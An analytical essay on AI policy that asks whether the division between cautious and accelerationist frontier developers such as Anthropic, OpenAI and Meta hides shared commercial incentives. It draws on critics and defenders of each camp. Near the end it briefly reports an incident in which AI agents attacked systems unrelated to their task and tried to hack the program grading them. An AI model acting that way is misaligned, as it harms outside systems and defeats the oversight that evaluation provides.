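# Cautious and aggressive AI developers: whether the two-camp picture of AI policy hides shared incentives

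## The two camps and what makes a choice false

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the best-known American ones. Since 2023, journalists, investors and politicians have sorted these companies, and the people who argue about them, into two camps. The cautious camp stresses the dangers of advanced AI and wants rules or a slower pace. The aggressive camp stresses the benefits, or the danger of falling behind China, and wants speed. In this picture, AI policy comes down to deciding which side to trust. Critics call this a false choice because both kinds of developer, and the governments that try to attract them, gain from the same race. Whether the critics are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what they mean by "false", which covers several complaints.

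The labels "cautious developer" and "aggressive developer" describe a public reputation. A company's conduct may or may not match it.

### Who stands where

Most observers put Anthropic on the cautious side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI in 2020. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's-who of the debate by the news agency AFP, he felt that OpenAI under Sam Altman was not taking AI's potential and dangers seriously enough. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) reports that Anthropic also helped write AI safety laws in New York and California. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia usually stand on the other side. UnHerd (2025) counts both among the "accelerationists", the usual name for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their leaders also talk about danger, but they see it in different places. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's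 Jensen Huang defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly because they give cybersecurity defenders more tools. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presents widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.

OpenAI is harder to place. In March 2026 Vox placed it towards the accelerationist end, together with Google and Meta. Six months later eNCA put it in a cautious middle with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while Axios described Altman as trying to occupy both sides. Where readers place the company will depend on whether they go by Altman's warnings or by OpenAI's investors.

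Those investors include Marc Andreessen, head of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Both call themselves accelerationists, and Tan argues that safety rules would crush small companies that cannot absorb the cost. The cautious side has investors too. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic against the White House (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety research. Justen reports this in *A guide to the AI tribes* and discloses working for an employer that takes money from the same donor.

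Among officials, President Trump, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios favor fast AI development. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* names two Republicans who objected, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Such politicians fit only loosely in the cautious camp. Justen traces the resistance on the populist right to distrust of big technology companies and to worries about jobs, children and religious values, whereas Amodei fears a global catastrophe.

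The campaigners and scientists are easier to sort. The cautious side, according to eNCA, includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years called such warnings overblown.

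At least four things place people in a camp: what they predict about the technology, what they think of regulation, whether they favour open-weight models, and where their money comes from. These often go together but need not. The nicknames "doomer" and "accelerationist" also overstate what most people on either side believe. The newsletter Slow Boring points out that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that true accelerationists are about as rare.

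### How the labels arose, 2023 to 2026

Both camps have roots older than ChatGPT, but their public quarrel began a few months after OpenAI released it in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the factions from that spring, reported that some insiders suspected Musk wanted the pause so that he could catch up. The guide already described the factions' membership as fluid. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, then published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google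 DeepMind all signed it.

A backlash followed. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, had started as a movement on Twitter (now X) in late 2022. Its founding idea was that the universe has a physical tendency towards greater intelligence, which humanity should embrace. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" brought a milder version to a wider public in 2023. Late that year OpenAI's board removed Altman, who returned within days, and commentators used the new vocabulary to explain it. In early 2024 Prospect described the events as a contest between doomers and accelerationists, adding that both sides sincerely believed in what they proposed. At this stage the camps were not divided by company. The heads of three rival developers had signed the same warning, and the fiercest clash took place inside OpenAI.

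Once the dispute moved to Washington, it divided AI companies from one another. Justen describes how accelerationist investors gained influence in the second Trump administration, which promised faster innovation in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Justen also describes how the Senate voted 99 to 1 that month against the investors' attempt to penalise states for regulating AI. In October 2025 Sacks attacked an Anthropic co-founder by name. By early 2026 Anthropic and a group of investors including OpenAI backers were financing rival political funds, and Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In July the chief executives published competing plans for AI within two weeks of each other. When Amodei called on the industry to slow down that September, with support from Altman and Musk, Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax.

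Even then, the companies' staffs were not divided the way the companies were. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as at odds with most of its industry, yet in the same week more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other rivals joined it in a petition. They asked the US government to help develop tools for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

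### Three ways a choice can be false

A dichotomy is a statement of the form "either A or B". It is sound when exactly one of the two must be true. "Either it's hot today or it's not hot today" is sound, but "Either it's hot today or it's cold today" is not. The Fallacy Files' *The Black-or-White Fallacy* uses this pair to show the usual mistake of treating two descriptions that exclude each other as though they covered every case. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define the fallacy, and Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the ‘False Dilemma Fallacy’ (FDF)*, complain of a "messy landscape" of textbook accounts. For AI policy, it helps to distinguish three failures.

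**There are other options.** The weather may be mild. In AI the matching error is to offer full speed or a halt, when few people want either. Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, observes that few participants consistently argue for flooring the accelerator or slamming on the brakes, and that most talk about steering. The plans of July 2026 bear this out. Hassabis proposed a standards body, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, to test models before release. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing but stopped short of a blanket ban on open-weight models. Neither plan is a vote for speed or for stopping. (Some writers respond by counting more camps, as the title of Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) suggests.)

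A choice can be false because both options are true of one actor. Excelsior OWL's *False Dilemma Fallacy*, a guide for students, gives the example of a person asked to choose ketchup or mustard for a hot dog, who may well want both. The usual example in AI is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI could destroy humanity, along with the prediction that things would otherwise go "really, really great" and the $7.3 billion Amodei had raised to build AI. The risk estimate fits a doomer, while the optimism and the fundraising fit a booster. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy, finds that many of the big players in the industry and the US government want to believe both a story in which AI escapes human control and one in which America races China. Its clearest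 example is Anthropic, which supports an international effort to pace AI that would need China's cooperation, while urging Washington to deny China advanced chips.

Critics of the two-camp picture sometimes overlook that a person or company can hold two beliefs even when the policies that follow from them are incompatible. A developer cannot speed up and slow down the same work at the same time. Showing that Amodei is both frightened and ambitious therefore refutes the sorting of people into camps, but it does not show that the choice between policies is false.

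**The contrast hides something both sides share.** Suppose two parents argue over whether to drive to the seaside or take the train. The choice is real if there is no other way to get there and they cannot do both. But both parents have already settled on the seaside without consulting the children, who wanted the mountains. Zhou (2026) writes in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* that AI optimists and pessimists disagree about pace, regulation and the odds of catastrophe, while the most influential corporate proposals all assume the same technological path and leave the same small group in control of it. The book *The AI Con* makes a related criticism of the two camps' beliefs. Its premise, according to the essay *Humanity's Gambit*, is that doomers and accelerationists are alike because both treat advanced AI as something godlike.

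The third failure is an objection to the question rather than an error of logic, since A and B may still exclude each other and cover every possibility. It is the most interesting of the three for AI policy because a critic can raise it while granting that the camps differ. It is also the easiest to overuse. Any two opponents share something, so the critic has to say what they share and why it matters more than what divides them. In Zhou's case, the opponents share a path and a set of people in charge. In *The AI Con*, they share a picture of the technology. According to critics of the two-camp framing, they mainly share a set of incentives.

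### Motive, incentive, conduct and outcome

Arguments about the two camps tend to mix up four things. A developer's motive is what its leaders want and believe. Its incentives are the rewards and penalties it faces regardless of what its leaders want, such as revenue, investment, talented staff and the goodwill of governments. Its conduct includes the models it trains and releases, the tests it runs and the contracts it signs. The outcome is what happens to everyone else.

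Much of the public quarrel concerns motive. In October 2025 Sacks attacked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, alleging a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Even if they were, Anthropic might still profit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, so it would be a mistake to treat sincerity as evidence that a company has no commercial interest in what it recommends. The opposite mistake, treating a commercial interest as evidence of insincerity, is just as common. In September 2026 Huang hinted that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was a way of creating demand for new products. The same reasoning would count against Nvidia,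 which, Zhou notes, had just reported $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue and had enormous interests of its own in AI's expansion.

Incentives can also change a company's conduct without changing its motives. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, argues that competition has already changed how Anthropic and OpenAI handle safety. Anthropic withdrew a promise to hold back unilaterally from building a model it did not know how to make safe, and OpenAI removed explicit bans on military uses from its policies.

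Two developers can differ in motive and still produce the same outcome, as two releases in February 2026 show. Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026) reports that Amodei left OpenAI because its models were improving faster than its safety work, and that OpenAI still tended to ship first and tighten its guardrails afterwards. The article calls the two companies' approaches competing doctrines. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and less than an hour later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A customer, or a third company deciding how fast it had to move, saw the frontier advance twice in an hour and no visible effect of the difference in doctrine. The example covers only the pace of releases. It doesn't show whether the two models were equally safe, or what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had waited.

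### A weak claim and a strong claim

Calling the choice between the two camps false can mean that they share important incentives or, more strongly, that the difference between them changes nothing that matters. Critics often argue for the weaker claim and then conclude the stronger one.

Shared incentives make the choice between the two camps false only if two further conditions hold. First, those incentives must determine how the companies behave, overriding both what their leaders want and any incentives the camps do not share. (Anthropic, for instance, has played up its image as the mission-driven company, so it has more to lose by appearing reckless.) Second, any remaining differences in behavior must have no effect on outcomes. Vox comes close to arguing the second. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the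 Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI. Vox reasons that if another major developer is willing to supply what Anthropic withholds, Anthropic's restraint "may matter little". It calls the significance of the differences unclear and expects them to narrow unless the government imposes safety rules on everyone.

Suppose two shops on the same street would both earn more by opening on Sundays. They share an incentive, but that alone isn't enough to tell whether both will open. If one stays closed, the outcome is the same for shoppers, who can still buy their milk next door, but the closed shop's staff get Sunday off. Whether the difference matters therefore depends on whether the question is about the shoppers or the staff.

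Evidence for the weak claim is not evidence for the strong one. Figures on revenue, investment or government contracts can show that both camps gain from the race, but not what either would do differently or what would follow if it did. The strong claim needs evidence about conduct and outcomes, ideally from cases where one developer held back and others had the chance to take its place. It is also much easier to refute, because a single important difference in outcome is enough. Such a difference would not refute the weak claim, and neither would proof that Amodei or anyone else is sincere, because a developer that turns down a contract on principle and loses the money faced the same incentive as the one that signed.

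## The case that both camps are running the same race

Critics who say that cautious and aggressive developers are running the same race rarely set out the whole argument. Some write about money, some about China, some about the beliefs that people in the industry share. Joined together, their points make a stronger case than any of them makes alone:

1. Every frontier developer gains investment, staff, customers and political influence by staying near the front, whatever its leaders believe.
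2. When the leaders' fears about AI conflict with those gains, the gains win.
3. The leaders' stated beliefs do not hold them back, because the same people who call AI dangerous also say that a rival must not get it first.
4. Fear of AI does not stop people from building it either. The fearful and the enthusiastic both think that superhuman AI is close and matters more than anything else, and people who think so want to be the ones who build it.
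5. Whatever one developer withholds, another will supply.

Therefore it makes no difference to where the race leads which camp is in front.

Hardly anyone disputes that the rewards are shared. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". It is much harder to show that a rival will supply whatever one developer withholds, and without that evidence the argument supports only the weak claim. Vox argued this for one case, the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI. Most critics focus instead on why caution fails to restrain the people who profess it, and they give three explanations.

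### When fear and profit conflict

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, thinks commercial incentives overwhelm good motives. In September 2026 he answered an essay in which Amodei had called for slower progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine, though he would not say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic had just finished its second profitable quarter in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already does, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*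 (2026), he writes more bluntly that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies and the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the industry's funders match that salary, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If nobody matches it, the evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. These objections apply to the plan regardless of Amodei's character.

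The more cynical version of the argument is easier to fault. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. His evidence is the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the company's report on criminals' use of its model. If both count as marketing, it is hard to think of anything Anthropic could publish that wouldn't. Trent also judges the warning by who gains from it, but a warning can benefit a company and still be true, as when a smoke alarm maker warns about fires.

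In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI challenged Anthropic's record, and Amodei replied with a list of nine cautious decisions that he said had lost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the main one, a delay in releasing the company's Mythos-class models. Anthropic had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it shared them only with a few selected partners, for defensive security work. Amodei thought the wait had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. He also listed biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

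*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Amodei's list of nine decisions with Calvin's list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house team to design chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other points better. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI is more dangerous than Amodei does, accepts that the nine decisions were costly, but believes that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. The two lists are compatible. Calvin's list shows that Anthropic is racing hard, but the race does not settle every decision, since Anthropic held back Mythos for four months after the model was finished.

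But that delay was a weak test, because a company several months ahead can give up part of its lead and remain in front. It would count against Karpf if Anthropic held back a finished model while a rival had one just as good. Such a test may come soon. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most needs time for safety research. If the company still waits then, Karpf is wrong about what wins. If it releases on schedule, the Mythos delay will look like a choice it could make only while it was ahead.

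Karpf's claim that all of Anthropic's proposals favour Anthropic no longer holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal safety law in most areas, and that obeying such a law should not protect a developer from being sued. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk. Karpf could fairly reply that a draft bill of Anthropic's, leaked only weeks earlier, would have overridden much state law, and that keeping existing liability is much weaker than the harsh penalties he wants.

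Karpf needs only the weak claim. He presents Amodei as the "less-bad" AI executive but still wants regulators who can impose real penalties, because he would not trust even a better company to police itself. One can accept this and still think it matters whether Anthropic or a less careful rival is ahead.

### Telling both stories at once

In his Internet Governance Project account of the danger story and the China race story, Milton Mueller focuses more on what executives say than on what they want. In the race story, the competitors are nations, and companies matter mainly as part of a national effort. Mueller considers this story, which implies that America should move fast and alone, incompatible with the danger story, which implies that the world should slow down together.

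He thinks they collided in June and July 2026. President Trump signed an executive order that praised light regulation and also set up government review of models before release. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI warned Washington privately that Chinese firms were catching up by "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's output. Huang's open letter against restricting open-weight models and the AI employees' petition for an international effort on pacing then appeared within two days of each other.

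The two stories are compatible. A driver can believe both that the road is icy, which is a reason to slow down, and that the last ferry leaves in an hour, which is a reason to speed up. How badly these reasons conflict depends on how much time there is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which on this view is part of the same plan, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. The need for China's help, which Mueller raises, remains a serious practical problem but doesn't make the plan contradictory. A country has little reason to help people who are trying to hold it back, and Amodei admits that some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

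Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. Winning the race is worth something only if the winner controls the AI, and the danger people warn about is that the winner may not. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that great-power competition is "suicidally reckless" if the makers' warnings are true.

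Amodei can escape this only if he believes that a careful developer will probably keep control of AI and a careless one may not. He does believe it, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. His two stories are therefore consistent only if he is right about how controllable AI is, and nobody can settle that by examining who profits.

Telling both stories blurs the labels, as Amodei's mix of fear and ambition does, but governments still have to choose between slowing down together and running ahead alone. Mueller would prefer that they do neither and let markets discipline AI like any other digital technology. People who tell both stories may also act differently from one another, as when Google and Microsoft signed Huang's letter and Anthropic did not.

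Not everyone tells both stories. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) describes how Trump rejected pacing in September as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Mueller has a point about wavering even in Trump's case, because in the same month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A forced choice would be the real test of anyone who tells both stories. If China offered a slowdown that outsiders could verify in return for access to advanced chips, Anthropic would have to decide which of its two fears was greater.

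### A shared picture of the technology

In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject both stories because they doubt the technology. Bender said in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that doomers and boosters both treat AI as real, imminent and inevitable. She called their views "the same position with just a different twist at the end", since one side adds that AI will kill us and the other that it will solve our problems.

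The book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy. They suspect that powerful people enjoy these estimates because they can imagine themselves saving the world while ignoring harm that has already happened. In January 2020, for instance, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driver's licence to footage of another man. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes the book's further complaint that people who cared about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, yet the industry is in a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy.

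If a belief is true, the fact that both camps share it is no objection to either of them. Two doctors may agree that a patient has cancer and disagree about whether to operate, and the patient still has a real decision to make. Bender and Hanna therefore have to show that the shared belief is false, and their case about AI's abilities has weakened since they finished writing in late 2024. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, points out that AI has since produced new mathematical proofs and automated large parts of programming. By October 2026 Calvin was complaining that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. None of this shows that AI will kill anyone, but it is no longer reasonable to say that both camps are excited about a product that doesn't work.

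Bender and Hanna's charge that both camps think AI is inevitable fits the people who run AI companies better than the people who want to close them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to shut down the largest computing centres, so he must think AI can be stopped. The charge fits Amodei much better, since he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible as well as undesirable.

Bender and Hanna also sometimes judge an idea by its origins. The hostile review criticizes them for tracing longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people in the far future, to the eugenics movement. That history doesn't show whether the view is correct. Their complaint about neglected harms doesn't have this weakness. Williams spent time in custody no matter how likely anyone thinks an AI catastrophe is, and lawmakers have limited time to address both kinds of harm. It would count against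 Bender and Hanna if the lawmakers who worried most about extinction also did the most about mistaken arrests.

### The founders who feared AI

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the people who fear it. AGI means AI about as capable as a person across most tasks.

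In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on advanced AI, with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then went to Thiel's home to ask for money, and Thiel put $1.85 million into what became DeepMind. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote a year later that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who considers AI a greater danger than nuclear war, invested early in DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

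Torres argues that frightened people did this because many of them expected somebody to build AGI eventually and thought it had better be them. Amodei still reasons this way when he says that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If others would have built AGI just as fast, the founders added little speed and perhaps some safety, but if not, they started the race they feared. Torres thinks there would probably be no race today without them. The evidence shows what they contributed, but not that nobody else would have done the same. Another investor might have put up $1.85 million, for example. Torres's claim would be weaker if records showed that companies without such fears were already planning equally ambitious systems, and stronger if records showed that those companies had no interest in building them.

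If Torres is right, though, fear of AI changed the world a great deal by bringing the race forward. That weakens the case for trusting a developer because it sounds worried, but it also weakens the strong claim that differences between the camps change nothing important. Torres also says that governments should stop listening to these people, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. That is a good reason to put someone else in charge, but not a reason to doubt that the danger is real.

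Some of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's racing are more convinced than Amodei that a leading company speeds up its rivals. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, and only then pause. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence pushes others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but says that a leader has more power to pull rivals towards safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. His main evidence is that rivals become interested in a practice after several recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Amodei also says that a company can do this, less powerfully, without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gets from leading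 is worth the extra acceleration of the field.

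## The case that the difference between the camps is real

Two opposing groups think it matters a great deal which camp comes out ahead. Defenders of cautious developers believe that a careful company at the front pulls its rivals towards safer practices. Advocates of speed believe that the same company is promoting rules that will slow America's growth and end its lead over China.

### The bet on a careful leader

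Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) forecast that AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade, because the computing power behind the largest models was growing tenfold a year and more of it predictably made models better. Nobody knew how to make such systems behave reliably, and a race between companies or countries could lead them to deploy untrustworthy ones. Anthropic argued that safety research was therefore necessary and that it needs the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and proving that large models are dangerous requires experimenting on them.

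So far this would justify a research institute with access to other people's models. To justify competing with other developers, Anthropic needs a further premise. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic's model should behave, states it. The document calls the company a "calculated bet", arguing that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others.

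Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, it may come sooner because Anthropic is competing. The company saw this problem early. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In 2023 Anthropic also said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. But it also warned against too much caution, since careful researchers who work only on outdated systems learn little about the dangerous ones.

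The race to the top is supposed to outweigh any acceleration. In such a race, competition raises safety standards because rivals copy the best practice. Anthropic's main attempt to start one was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the policy's if-then promises, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards if, for instance, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. The company hoped that rivals would publish similar policies, that these would become industry standards, and that governments would eventually write them into law.

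Rivals might copy a safety practice because their customers want it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which helped it win business from large companies. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a LessWrong post by a critic, even grants that customers complain about untrustworthy models, and that once one developer finds a fix, the others have to match it. But customers mostly complain about faults they notice. A bank will leave a supplier whose model invents figures, but has much less reason to leave because of a small chance that the model helps a stranger build a weapon.

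If the bet is sound, rivals should adopt Anthropic's safety practices, Anthropic should be able to sustain those practices while staying near the front, and the evidence it gathers there should persuade governments to act where one company cannot. Anthropic (2026) assessed its own framework in February 2026 and was most pleased with the first of these results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have done so. Whether their conduct changed as well is a separate question. Anthropic also found that it could sustain the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025.

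The third prediction did much worse. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would serve as a public alarm, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were out before such studies finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later also looked impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers does not yet exist.

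Anthropic then divided its policy into what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. Goldman cites this change as a promise withdrawn under competition. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments nobody would follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry applies to the race to the top in general, because rivals that copy the leader's practices can also copy its retreats, which is easier.

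Since then the company has relied less on setting an example and has asked for more legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures had been the right step while the dangers were vague, and that it was encouraging to see other developers come to agree with Anthropic's positions. He now wanted rules closer to those for aircraft. An outside body would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

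By September Amodei wanted to slow the whole field. He argues that a pause three years earlier would have been useless because models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei presents pacing as a way to encourage the race to the top, but Anthropic can take only the first of its three steps alone. The other two depend on its competitors and foreign governments. In effect, he now thinks a good example has to be followed by a limit that binds every developer at once.

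### Scott Alexander's three arguments

Many people who hear warnings about AI's dangers suspect a commercial scheme. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this suspicion, all of which he thinks are plainly false. In one, companies call their product dangerous to make it sound powerful. In another, they talk about extinction to distract people from plagiarism and water use. In the most popular, they seek regulatory capture, so that only a few large companies are allowed to build AI.

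Alexander's first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research given higher priority. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is not far from what many academics believe. The companies cannot have invented a fear that so many outsiders share. But the survey doesn't show that the fear is justified, and because Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff, it doesn't show that outsiders are equally worried.

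Alexander also lists people who left jobs, and in one case risked money, to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to spend his time on the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. The owner of an AI company can evidently profit from reassuring people about AI as well as from alarming them.

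The second argument is that Amodei's concern about AI cannot have begun as a way to sell Claude, because he already held it in 2013. In October of that year, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology, he took part in a 62-page discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate.

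Alexander then tells a story that helps the critics too. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would avoid a catastrophic race, perhaps under an international body like NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei led the faction that put safety first, Brockman led the one that put business first, and Brockman usually won. The disagreement was clearly real and helps to explain why Amodei later left, but it also shows sincere caution mostly losing to commercial pressure inside one company.

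Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's dealings with Washington give this some support. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that when Sacks attacked Jack Clark in October 2025, he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A company seeking favourable rules would be unlikely to start by antagonising the people who write them. Still, a strategy that annoys a government can please customers. Kahn calls Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI both a sincere call to action and a "novella-length marketing message", because the remedies Amodei wants match what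 Anthropic already sells.

All three arguments are about motive, and they make it very hard to believe that Amodei is pretending. They don't show what Anthropic will do when caution hurts its business, because a sincere person faces the same investors and competitors as a cynic. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic Trent dismissed as marketing, makes the same distinction. In posts reproduced in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone it down in public. Yet after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon concluded that both were "gambling with our lives". If Coxon is right, Alexander has refuted the cynics but hasn't weakened the case that the two camps share incentives.

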